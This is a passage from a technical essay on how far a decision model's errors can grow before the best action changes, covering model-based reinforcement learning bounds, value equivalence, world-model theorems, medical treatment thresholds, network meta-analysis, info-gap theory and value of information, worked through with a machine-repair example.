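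For a margin of 0.5 at γ = 0.9, an average transition error below 0.0028 along each policy's path is then enough to stay within the margin. The model could be off by 0.1 in some state, as long as each policy spends less than 2.8% of its discounted time there and the model is exact elsewhere.

This condition is much easier to satisfy than a limit on the worst error, but harder to check in advance, because the decision-maker doesn't know the optimal policy and finds the model's policy only by planning with the model. Dann and colleagues warn that a strong optimizer will find and exploit even small inaccuracies, so the new policy may constantly visit a state that was rarely visited before, because the model overstates its value. A low average error on existing data doesn't prevent this. If the new policy visits some states up to κ times as often as they appear in the data, Dann and colleagues'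 bound on the value error grows by a factor of κ.

Their remedy is to train the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. I think this is more promising than trying to meet the worst-case limit everywhere, since at long horizons almost no model learned from data can meet it.

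The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how much this assumption can matter, using a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each target has a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving.

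Talvitie compares two models that make the same errors when they start from a real image. In one, a misplaced bullseye creates an image unlike any in the training data, which leads to further errors. After a few steps the targets disappear, and the model is useless for planning. The other model makes reasonable predictions even from a flawed image, so its errors stay small. Because the two models have the same one-step error, Talvitie also gives a bound based on the error in the predicted state at each later step. This bound is lower for a model that recovers from its errors.

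### A correct value function can still give the wrong policy

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári show that a model's policy can lose an arbitrarily large amount even when the model's state values V̂ equal the true values V in every state. Judging a model by how close V̂ is to V, as some papers do, is therefore not enough.

A simple case of their construction has two actions and γ = 0.9. The safe action gives a reward of 0 now and leads to a state with value 10. The tempting action gives a reward of 9 now and leads to a state with value −10. Suppose the model values both later states correctly but wrongly predicts that the task ends after either action.

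| | True action-value | Model's action-value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Tempting action | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 9 |
| Value of the state (the larger of the two) | 9 | 9 |

The model's value for the starting state is exactly right, but the agent takes the tempting action and loses 9. Both action-values are off by 9, but the state's value is the maximum of the two, and that maximum is still correct. This doesn't affect the half-margin rule, which uses the error in the action-values.

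Accurate state values are enough if the agent compares the actions using the true transition probabilities. In the example, it would then calculate 9 for the safe action and 0 for the tempting one. For this case, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári bound the loss by 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the state values. An agent might be able to compare actions this way if it has an accurate simulator for the next step but only rough estimates of what comes later.

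When the agent must also rely on the model for the transitions, a bound on the error in the action-values still limits the loss but can greatly overstate it. Hardt and Recht first bound this error and then convert it into a loss, which gives a bound of 2γ/(1−γ)² times the error in predicting the value of the next state. The direct bound that Ávila Pires and Szepesvári discuss has only one factor of 1/(1−γ). For prediction errors of the same size, Hardt and Recht's bound is therefore ten times as large at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times as large at γ = 0.99.

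## Does choosing correctly require an accurate model?

Choosing correctly in a single task doesn't require an accurate model, because a model can be wrong about almost every transition and still rank the actions correctly. But an agent that chooses well across a wide enough range of tasks must have fairly accurate information about the transition probabilities, and an outsider can recover those probabilities from its choices.

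### Different models with the same values

Suppose that running the worn machine for another month leaves it either in good condition, worth 20, or in poor condition, worth 16, with equal probability. The owner's model predicts a middling condition, worth 18, every time. The model never predicts the right condition, so its transition error is 1, the largest possible. But the average is 18 both in the model and in reality, so running the machine for another month is worth 9 + 0.9 × 18 = 25.2 in both. Repairing it is worth 26, so the owner correctly chooses to repair it if the model is right about everything else.

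Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such models value equivalent. Their definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy π. It takes a function v that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)],

where π picks the action and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

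In the example, the two models agree on the function that assigns 20, 18 and 16 to the three conditions, but disagree on most other functions. Suppose a new spare part raised the value of a middling machine to 19.5 and left the other values unchanged. Using the model, the owner would calculate the value of running on as 9 + 0.9 × 19.5 = 26.55 and would run the machine on. Its true value would still be 25.2, so the owner would lose 0.8 compared with the best action.

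Each additional function rules out more models. With ten states, an action taken in a given state has ten transition probabilities, and nine of them are free because they must add up to 1. Requiring the correct average for one function leaves eight free, and nine independent requirements leave none. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies.

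A learned model will rarely match any function exactly. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) allows each one-step result to be off by up to ε. If this holds for every policy and its true value function, then every policy's value in the model is within ε/(1−γ) of its true value, and following the model's best policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The first action is right whenever this loss is below the margin g, which means ε < g(1−γ)/2. This is the same as the earlier limit on reward error. For the machine, with a margin of 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.04. Transition error has no separate limit, so a model can mix up states freely as long as the averages are nearly right.

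### When a more accurate model makes a worse choice

A model with limited capacity can't represent everything accurately, and it may be accurate about details that don't matter to the decision. The forum post *More accurate models can be worse* gives the example of a hungry tourist whose map of restaurants and sights is replaced with a book of every resident's address. The book contains far more information about the city, but it doesn't help the tourist find a restaurant.

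One commenter objects that a model is accurate only relative to the questions one asks, and that the book does badly on the tourist's questions. That is a fair point about the word "accurate", but the practical problem remains because developers usually train and score models on how well they predict data, whether or not the data matter to the decision.

Lee and colleagues construct a case in which this leads to the wrong choice every time. An agent must choose between two programs, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Each program's log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries. An irrelevant entry is "yes" with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. The model has only one adjustable number per program, which applies to all eleven entries.

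The number that makes the logs most likely is the average rate of "yes":

- for the better program, (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or about 0.16
- for the worse program, (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11, or about 0.85

The agent therefore always picks the worse program and loses 0.5. A model fitted to the success entry alone would predict the logs as a whole less well, but the agent would choose correctly. In general, the choice is wrong whenever the number of irrelevant entries, multiplied by the difference in their rates, exceeds the margin. Here a single irrelevant entry would be enough, because the difference in rates is 0.8 and the margin is 0.5.

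Irrelevant detail would not hurt a model with a separate number for each entry, so how much it hurts depends on how restricted the model is. Grimm and colleagues found this in experiments on small navigation and control tasks, where they limited the complexity of the transition model and compared fitting it to values with fitting it to transitions. Fitting to values led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits.

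Accurate detail can also slow down learning. *Should Models Be Accurate?* (Saleh, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers k states that have the same value and lead to the same next states. A learner whose model merges them can update all k values in one step, while a learner with the accurate model needs k steps.

### Why many tasks do require accuracy

If a repair is worth 8 and the owner correctly keeps the machine running, we can infer only that the probability of the machine holding is above 0.8. Now suppose the owner faces ten such jobs, in which a repair is worth 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 9.5. If the owner chooses correctly every time, and keeps the machine running when a repair is worth 8.5 but repairs it when a repair is worth 9.5, the probability must be between 0.85 and 0.95. An owner can't reliably make all ten choices correctly without knowing roughly how often the machine holds.

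Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this idea into a theorem about agents that pursue goals. Their assumptions are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the state, receives the goal as an input, and doesn't randomize.
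- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- On every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1−δ times the highest achievable. The number δ is its failure rate.

They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how its developers trained it.

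One can find the probability p that the machine holds by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent must run the machine ten times, repairing it after each breakdown. Before it starts, it presses a green or a red button. It succeeds with green if the machine holds at most r times, and with red if the machine holds more than r times. The agent can't influence how often the machine holds, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

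One then repeats the question for every r from 0 to 10. If p is 0.9, the machine holds at most eight times with probability 0.26, and at most nine times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses red up to r = 8 and switches to green at r = 9. It switches there only if p is between about 0.84 and 0.93, so its choices show that p is in that range. With more tries, the range gets narrower.

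An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, but only where the margin is small, meaning that the two outcomes are almost equally likely. This happens only when r is close to the correct switching point. At r = 8, pressing the wrong button would cut the agent's chance of success from 0.74 to 0.26, which is 64% short of the best. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can't make that mistake, because it can fall at most 10% short.

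For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

A goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1, so the right-hand side is also √(p(1−p)/(N(1−δ))). Apart from the factor 1−δ, this is the standard error one would get by watching the machine N times and counting how often it holds. The table shows the bound for p = 0.9:

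| Tries | Failure rate | Bound on the error in p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.0060 |

Lengthening the goals improves the bound much more than making the agent more reliable does. If an agent succeeds even half as often as the best possible agent on sufficiently long goals, it must have accurate information about p.

The bound is weak for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, then with 50 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore do well on these goals without knowing how often a rare accident happens, or even that it can happen.

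The theorem also requires goals that take several steps. If the agent must reach its target in the very next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to get there. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind makes choices that give no useful bound on any transition probability.

When the method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the worst-case assumption about failure rates. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests that the assumption is stronger than necessary.

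### From the worst case to the average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case assumption with low average regret and allows the agent to randomize. Regret is normalized as 1 minus the ratio of the agent's probability of success to the highest achievable probability.

The proof treats each question as a bet between two opposite outcomes. Let the likelier outcome have probability ½ + m and the other ½ − m. Nayebi calls m the margin, but the two bets differ in success probability by 2m, so the decision margin as defined earlier is twice as large. If the agent picks the wrong bet with probability w, it succeeds with probability

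(1−w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best possible is ½ + m, so the normalized regret is

δ = 2mw/(½ + m) = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

This identity shows how much a low regret reveals about the agent's choices. If its regret on a bet is at most 0.05, then w is at most 0.05 divided by the factor 4m/(1 + 2m):

| m | Chance of the likelier outcome | Factor 4m/(1 + 2m) | Highest w if regret is at most 0.05 |
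|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.077 | 0.65 |

At m = 0.4, the agent can pick the wrong bet at most about 6% of the time and stay within the regret limit. At m = 0.02, it can pick the wrong bet 65% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and still stay within the limit. Even if it always picked the wrong bet, its regret would be only 0.077. Low regret therefore constrains the agent's choices only where the margin is large.

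This still reveals the transition probabilities, because few of the questions are close. With 10,000 tries and p = 0.9, there are 10,001 possible values of r, and m is below 0.25 for only about 40 of them. On all the others, low regret forces the agent to choose correctly most of the time. Nayebi picks a cutoff c for m, ignores the bets below it, and applies the identity to the rest. Averaged over all transitions, the error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

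√((1+2c)/(1−2c))/√N + δ̄ · (1+2c)/(4c),

plus a term of order 1/N, where δ̄ is the average regret. For N = 10,000, c = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.02, this comes to about 0.017 + 0.030 = 0.047.

More tries shrink the first part but not the second. An agent with low average regret can be completely wrong about a small share of the transitions, however long the goals are. Richens and colleagues rule this out by requiring competence on every goal, so their bound goes to zero as the goals get longer. Assuming only low average regret is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee.

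### How much one task demands

The two answers are compatible because they concern different numbers of tasks. A single task requires the agent to identify the best action, while a broad family of tasks requires it to do so many times, and those choices together determine the probabilities.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how little information about the environment one task demands. They start with all possible transition probabilities equally likely and ask how much one learns from seeing an optimal policy for a single reward function. With n states and m actions, one learns exactly n·log₂ m bits for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward. This is just enough to specify one action in each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, while a full transition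 model of that size contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities.

Nayebi shows the same difference for a single event. An agent that always bets correctly at even odds reveals only whether the event's probability is above or below one half, so it bets the same way whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. If the agent must instead choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, its choice shows whether the event's probability is above or below that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the probability estimated from the agent's choices is at most 1/(2K), which is 0.5 for one lottery and 0.05 for ten. The ten jobs with different repair values worked in the same way.

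The same holds for value equivalence. The model that always predicted a middling condition was good enough until the value of that condition changed. An owner can safely use it if prices will stay as they are today, but needs a model that predicts the actual conditions if she expects prices to vary.

### Limits of these theorems

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partially observed environments and to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. According to Nayebi, the goals in this extension must still be fully observed.

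Nayebi drops that requirement too and obtains a result about memory. Suppose two machines look the same today, but one was overhauled last week. If the overhauled machine will very probably hold and the other will very probably break, an agent that doesn't remember the overhaul must treat them alike and will often bet wrongly on at least one. To keep its regret low, an agent must therefore remember past differences that reverse a bet with a wide margin, but it needn't remember those that affect only close bets.

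These results on recovering transition probabilities all assume finitely many states. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other also excludes irreversible outcomes. If a breakdown destroyed the machine permanently, the agent couldn't run it N times, and the argument would fail. The number of questions also grows quickly. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10 million transitions to ask about, each at many values of r.

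The theorems show that the agent's choices contain information about the environment, but they don't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They also assume that someone tells the agent which task it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead considers agents that observe only their own history, so anything they know about the environment has to be in their memory.

The choice of tasks matters most. The goals in these proofs are designed to isolate one transition at a time, and Harwood and colleagues find them unnatural compared with maximizing a reward. An agent could handle many different ordinary tasks without facing a question like "at most eight times out of ten". If a repair were never worth more than 5, an owner who always kept running the machine would make the right choice in every job, and an observer would learn only that the machine holds at least half the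 time.

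## How far can one assumption move before another action becomes best?

In the workshop example, the probability that the machine holds can fall from 0.9 to 0.8 before repairing is as good as running on. Running on is worth 10p, where p is this probability, and repairing is worth 8, so the two are equal at p = 0.8, the indifference point. The tolerance of 0.1 is the margin (1) divided by the rate at which the value of running on changes with p (10). A rise in p widens the margin, so no increase can make repairing the better action.

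The owner needs to know p to calculate the true margin, but not the indifference point. If the payoffs of 10 and 8 are right, the owner only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.8.

### From margin to tolerance

The same calculation works for any quantity in a model, such as a price or a failure rate. Call the quantity θ and its current estimate θ₀. If a₁ is the best action at θ₀, its lead over each alternative b is Q(a₁; θ) − Q(b; θ). As θ moves away from θ₀, a₁ stays best until it reaches an indifference point, where one of these leads is zero. The tolerance is the distance from θ₀ to the nearest indifference point. If a lead shrinks at a constant rate, the distance to its indifference point is the lead at θ₀ divided by that rate.

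When an assumption changes, the first action to become as good as the best one may not be the current second-best. Suppose the price of steel is 1 today and could change to s. Running on is worth 9 at any price. Repairing uses steel parts and is worth 10 − 2s, while scrapping the machine is worth 3s. At today's price, repairing is worth 8 and scrapping is worth 3, as before. If the price falls to 0.5, repairing is worth as much as running on. If the price rises, repairing becomes worth less, but scrapping is worth as much as running on once the price reaches 3. An owner who compared only the top two actions would wrongly conclude that no price rise could change the best action.

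Finding the indifference points can be impractical, for example when each value comes from a long simulation, but a bound on the rates of change still guarantees some tolerance. If no action-value changes by more than L per unit of θ, a move of less than g/(2L) changes every value by less than g/2, so the best action stays best by the half-margin rule. For the price of steel, L is 3 and the guaranteed radius is 1/6, although the price could actually fall by 0.5 before another action became best. For the probability of holding, the guaranteed radius is 0.05, half the actual tolerance, because the formula allows for the value of repairing to rise while the value of running on falls. If the difference between any two action-values is known to change by at most K per unit of θ, the guaranteed radius is g/K, which here gives the full 0.1.

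The same calculation works for later values. In the sequential version of the example, repairing is worth 26 and the other action 25.2. The 26 includes 0.9 × 20, where 20 is the value of the repaired machine afterwards. That 20 can fall by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, before the two actions tie.

### Two small changes at once

Analysts often vary one assumption at a time and keep the others at their best estimates, which can miss a reversal. Suppose the payoff of 10 from a machine that holds is uncertain too. With p at 0.9, it can fall to 8.89 before repairing is as good. The owner thinks that p could be as low as 0.84 and the payoff as low as 9.3, and neither change alone alters the choice:

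| Probability of holding | Payoff if it holds | Value of running on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.00 | run on |
| 0.84 | 10 | 8.40 | run on |
| 0.90 | 9.3 | 8.37 | run on |
| 0.84 | 9.3 | 7.81 | repair |

The first change uses up 60% of its tolerance and the second 63%, which adds up to more than 100%. This sum is exact when the values are linear in the assumptions. If assumption i could move by uᵢ on its own before a particular rival caught up, and it moves by δᵢ in that direction, the rival stays behind as long as

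δ₁/u₁ + δ₂/u₂ + … < 1.

A move in the other direction counts as negative, so changes can cancel. In the worst case, ten assumptions that each use up a tenth of their tolerance produce a tie. The sum of 1.23 in the table is slightly too high because the payoff multiplies the probability (the exact figure is 1.19), but it correctly predicts the reversal.

### Treatment thresholds

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treating is better than not treating by pB − (1−p)H. This is zero at the threshold probability

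P_t = 1/(1 + B/H).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents this formula as the classic model of the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. If the benefit is 9 and the harm is 1, the threshold is 0.1. A doctor who estimates the probability at 0.3 should treat, with a margin of 2. The margin changes by B + H = 10 per unit of probability, so the tolerance is 0.2. Treating is best at any probability above 0.1, so the doctor doesn't need to know whether it is 0.2 or 0.5.

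The threshold depends on B and H, which are also estimates. If the harm were 4, the threshold would rise to 0.31 and the same patient should not be treated. Patients may also weigh harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by a weight for how bad the patient considers it relative to the disease, so a patient who minds the harm twice as much has twice the threshold.

They also warn that the classic formula double-counts when the event that treatment should prevent is part of the definition of the disease, as with recurrent blood clots. In that case they assume the patient has the disease and calculate a threshold for the risk of the event instead. Treatment is worthwhile if the risk without treatment exceeds the treatment's harm divided by the share of events it prevents. With a harm of 0.02 and a drug that prevents 80% of events, the threshold is 0.025.

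### Threshold analysis of medical guidelines

A medical guideline panel may have to choose among dozens of treatments using trials that each compare only a few. Network meta-analysis combines these trials and uses indirect comparisons to rank all the treatments. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) examines how large the bias in a piece of evidence would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be.

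*Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) uses a formula instead of repeatedly altering the data. For each rival treatment, the formula divides its estimated distance from the best treatment by the influence of one trial result on that distance. This is again a lead divided by a rate. The positive and negative answers closest to zero are the thresholds for that result.

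One of their cases compares six clot-dissolving treatments using 14 trials. The outcome is the log-odds ratio of death, on which a change of 0.01 alters the odds by about 1%. Treatment 3 is the best, but small changes in any of three trials would be enough to replace it:

| Trial | Treatments compared | Change that alters the choice | New best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 and 3 | −0.01 | 6 |
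| 35 | 5 and 3 | −0.06 | 5 |
| 11 | 5 and 1 | −0.14 | 5 |

Trial 34 is the only one that compares treatments 3 and 6 directly, and it found almost no difference between them. All three thresholds lie within the trials' 95% confidence intervals, so random error alone could have decided the recommendation. For seven other trials, no plausible change would alter the recommendation. Phillippo and colleagues suggest that guideline authors would probably recommend any of treatments 3, 5 and 6, provided costs and side effects give no reason to choose between them.

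Joint changes also matter in this case, because one trial compared treatments 1, 3 and 4, and a flaw in how it was run could bias two results at once. Raising the log-odds ratio of treatment 3 against treatment 1 by 0.12 makes treatment 4 the best. Raising it by 0.14, and that of treatment 4 against treatment 1 by 0.02, makes treatment 5 the best. The 0.14 increase is enough to displace treatment 3, but the 0.02 increase makes treatment 4 look slightly worse, so treatment 5 becomes the best instead. If only the log-odds ratio of treatment 4 against treatment 1 changed, it would take a change of 5.28 to make treatment 5 the best.

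Several trials can also share a bias. No single trial comparing treatments 1 and 2 has much influence on the choice, but a much smaller bias is enough to change the choice when it affects all of them.

A second case, on social anxiety, has a much more robust result. It covers 41 treatments, 100 trials and 84 direct comparisons, and the best treatment is group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine. The smallest threshold is 0.46 standard deviations, and only five comparisons have thresholds below 0.8, a common benchmark for a large effect. If all drug treatments shared a bias, it would have to reach 0.67 to change the recommendation. Reviewers can concentrate on those five comparisons instead of checking all 84.

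A large threshold is reassuring only if the bias is likely to be smaller. Threshold analysis doesn't detect bias or estimate its size, so someone still has to judge how biased the evidence could be. Phillippo and colleagues note that even a large trial can be biased by more than the width of its confidence interval. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, nevertheless propose using threshold analysis in place of GRADE, a standard system for rating the quality of evidence. A quality rating alone doesn't show whether a flaw could change the recommendation, and threshold analysis does.

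### Probabilities that feed into other probabilities

A doctor's estimate of 0.3 may itself come from a belief network, which calculates the probability of a conclusion from many smaller probabilities. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, study how far one of these inputs must move to change the conclusion. In their example, there is smoke in a building, but nobody has reported people leaving. The network gives a probability of fire of 0.25. They looked for single changes that would raise it to 0.5, the indifference point for a bet at even odds. Either of these would do:

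- raising the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03
- lowering the probability of smoke without a fire from 0.01 to 0.003

By contrast, the prior probability that someone tampered with the alarm would have to rise from 0.02 to 0.80.

A change of 0.02 can matter a lot for one input and hardly at all for another. Chan and Darwiche find a general limit by measuring changes in odds, p/(1−p). When one input probability of a two-valued variable changes, the odds of any conclusion change by at most the same factor as the odds of that input. For example, raising the probability of fire from 0.25 to 0.5 triples its odds, so a single input can cause this change only if its own odds at least triple or fall to a third or less. The limit applies to networks of this kind whatever their structure.

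This result and a treatment threshold together give a tolerance for every such input. Lowering the probability from 0.3 to the threshold of 0.1 divides its odds by about 3.9, so the doctor's decision remains best if one input's odds change by less than this factor. An input of 0.5 can then be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79, but an input of 0.01 can only be from 0.003 to 0.037. Inputs near 0 or 1 therefore need the most care. Changing a tiny probability to exactly zero changes its odds by an infinite factor, and in one of the paper's examples this moves the probability of a conclusion from 0.5 to 0.

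When several inputs change, the limit applies to each in turn, and the factors multiply. Doubling the odds of each of two inputs could change the conclusion's odds by as much as a factor of 4, just enough to reverse the treatment decision. Chan and Darwiche's later *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* shows how to find the joint change that reaches a desired conclusion while changing the network's probabilities the least.

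### Stability radius and info-gap theory

The distance to the nearest indifference point is a stability radius, which is the largest distance from an estimate within which some condition always holds. Here the condition is that the chosen action remains best.

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, uses a different condition. An action must bring at least a required reward r_c, and the preferred action is the one that meets this requirement over the largest range of errors. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, writes the robustness of action q as

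α̂(q, r_c) = max{α ≥ 0 : r_c ≤ R(q, u) for every u in U(α, ũ)}.

Here u is the uncertain quantity, ũ its estimate, R(q, u) the reward, and U(α, ũ) a region around the estimate that grows with α.

This can lead to a different choice from maximizing expected value. If the workshop owner requires an expected value of at least 7, running on meets the requirement as long as p is at least 0.7, so its robustness is 0.2. Repairing is worth 8 whatever p is, so its robustness is unlimited and the owner should repair. If she requires 8.5, repairing never meets the requirement, so she should run on, even though the robustness of running on is then only 0.05.

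Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim intends the theory for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little more than a guess, and that we learn little from a radius around a bad guess. He proves that once the range of possible values extends beyond the radius, widening it further doesn't change the result. He also shows how much the estimate matters with an example of splitting money between two assets to earn a required reward of 10. If their estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% of the money in the first asset and has a radius of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, it puts half in each and the radius is 14.1.

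The action with the larger radius can fail over more of the possible range. Suppose a firm estimates demand at 100 units, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Plan A is acceptable if demand is between 80 and 120, and plan B if it is between 90 and 1,000. Plan A has a radius of 20 and plan B only 10, so plan A ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though it fails over most of the range. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) makes the same objection with a graph of two such actions.

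Ben-Haim (2010) replies in an FAQ that the analysis is not local, because the regions around the estimate usually grow without limit. He says it doesn't assume the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. He adds that a worst-case analysis requires a known range of possible values, which decision-makers may not have, while they often know the minimum reward they would accept. Under certain conditions, he says, the more robust action is also more likely to achieve that minimum.

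This reply answers the charge that info-gap theory assumes a good estimate, but not the problem with plans A and B. The regions may grow without limit, but the calculation for each action stops at the first failure, so results beyond that point don't affect it. The link between robustness and probability would solve this where its conditions hold, but someone with only a rough guess will find them hard to check. A radius is most useful to a decision-maker who has separate evidence about how large the error could be. Likewise, the owner's tolerance of 0.1 is reassuring if 0.9 comes from a thousand similar machines, but not if it is a guess. Ben-Haim treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgement.

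### When information is worth nothing

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning it rather than before. If no possible finding would move the estimate past an indifference point, the choice stays the same and the information has no value for this decision.

Suppose an inspection would show the owner whether p is 0.85 or 0.95, which are equally likely. She would keep running the machine in both cases, so the inspection is worthless to her, even though it would make her estimate more accurate. Now suppose it would show that p is 1 with probability 2/3 or 0.7 with probability 1/3. The average is still 0.9, but at 0.7 she would repair the machine instead of running it and gain 8 − 7 = 1. The inspection is therefore worth 1/3, before subtracting its cost.

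*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this to medical tests by deriving two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should test between the two, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

Before giving the earlier treatment, with its benefit of 9, harm of 1 and threshold of 0.1, a doctor may be able to order a test that detects 90% of cases, correctly clears 80% of healthy patients, and carries a risk equivalent to a loss of 0.1. The doctor should test if the probability of disease is between about 0.04 and 0.41. At 0.6, even a negative result would leave the probability at 0.16, so the doctor would treat anyway. At 0.42, a negative result would lower it to 0.08 and change the decision, but the test's expected gain of 0.086 is smaller than the 0.1 loss from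 its risk.

Two findings can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.84 or 0.96, and the payoff from a machine that holds is independently equally likely to be 9.3 or 10.7. If the owner learns only one of these, running on is worth at least 8.37, so she keeps running it. If she learns both, there is a one-in-four chance that both are low, in which case running on is worth 7.81 and she gains 0.19 by repairing instead. The two findings together are therefore worth about 0.05, which she would miss if she evaluated them one at a time.

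## When does a whole policy stay optimal under perturbation?

A whole policy stays optimal if the value error is below half of the smallest margin across all states. This condition can be strict, because one state with two nearly equal actions sets the limit for the entire policy.

Suppose the workshop owner now hires one of two mechanics each month, and both charge the same. A machine in good condition earns 10 a month, and one in poor condition earns nothing. If she hires mechanic A, the machine will be in good condition next month with probability 0.9, whatever its condition today. With mechanic B, the probability is 0.8 if the machine is in good condition today and 0.1 if it is in poor condition. With γ = 0.9, the action-values are:

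| Condition today | Hire A | Hire B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 91.0 | 90.1 | 0.9 |
| Poor | 81.0 | 73.8 | 7.2 |

The best policy is always to hire A. The smallest margin is 0.9, so a value error below 0.45 leaves the whole policy unchanged. An error as large as 2 still could not change the choice of A for a poor machine, where the tolerance is 3.6, but it might change the choice to B for a good one.

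With a value error of e, the half-margin rule guarantees the right action in every state whose margin is above 2e. A wrong choice therefore first becomes possible when e reaches half the smallest margin, and the number of possible wrong choices at larger errors depends on how the margins are distributed. An error of 2 could make 1% of the choices wrong if 1% of states have margins near 1 and the rest have margins above 10, but it could make all of them wrong if every margin is near 1.

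A stock-ordering problem in Tan and Hartman (2011), *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, shows how uneven margins can be. A shop can store three items, which cost $20 each to produce and sell for $150. In each period, customers want zero, one or two items with equal probability. Each order costs about $40, and owing a customer an item costs about $100. The best policy is to restock to three items whenever the stock is one or lower, and otherwise to order nothing.

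| Items in stock | Best order | Closest alternative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (one owed) | 4 | 3 | $5.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | $5.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | $0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | $34.50 |
| 3 | 0 | none | – |

The policy is worth between about $720 and $930, depending on the starting stock, but a value error as small as $0.43 could change the order when one item is left. Errors of up to $2.75 leave the other choices unchanged. It is also hard to learn a model that is accurate in every state. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári point out that the largest error over all states tends to fall slowly when the data cover some states much better than others.

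### Which rewards keep a policy optimal?

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes exactly which rewards keep a policy optimal when only the rewards are uncertain. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and V^π the list of state values under policy π. Each row of the matrix P_π gives the probabilities of the next state under π, and P_a does the same for taking action a in every state. I is the identity matrix.

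1. The value of following π is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so V^π = R + γP_πV^π. Solving for V^π gives V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.
2. Taking action a once and following π afterwards is worth R + γP_aV^π.
3. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-off change improves it in any state. This is Bellman's optimality condition, from which Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also begin the proof. It requires R + γP_πV^π ≥ R + γP_aV^π for every action a.
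4. R cancels, leaving (P_π − P_a)V^π ≥ 0.

Substituting the first line into the last gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

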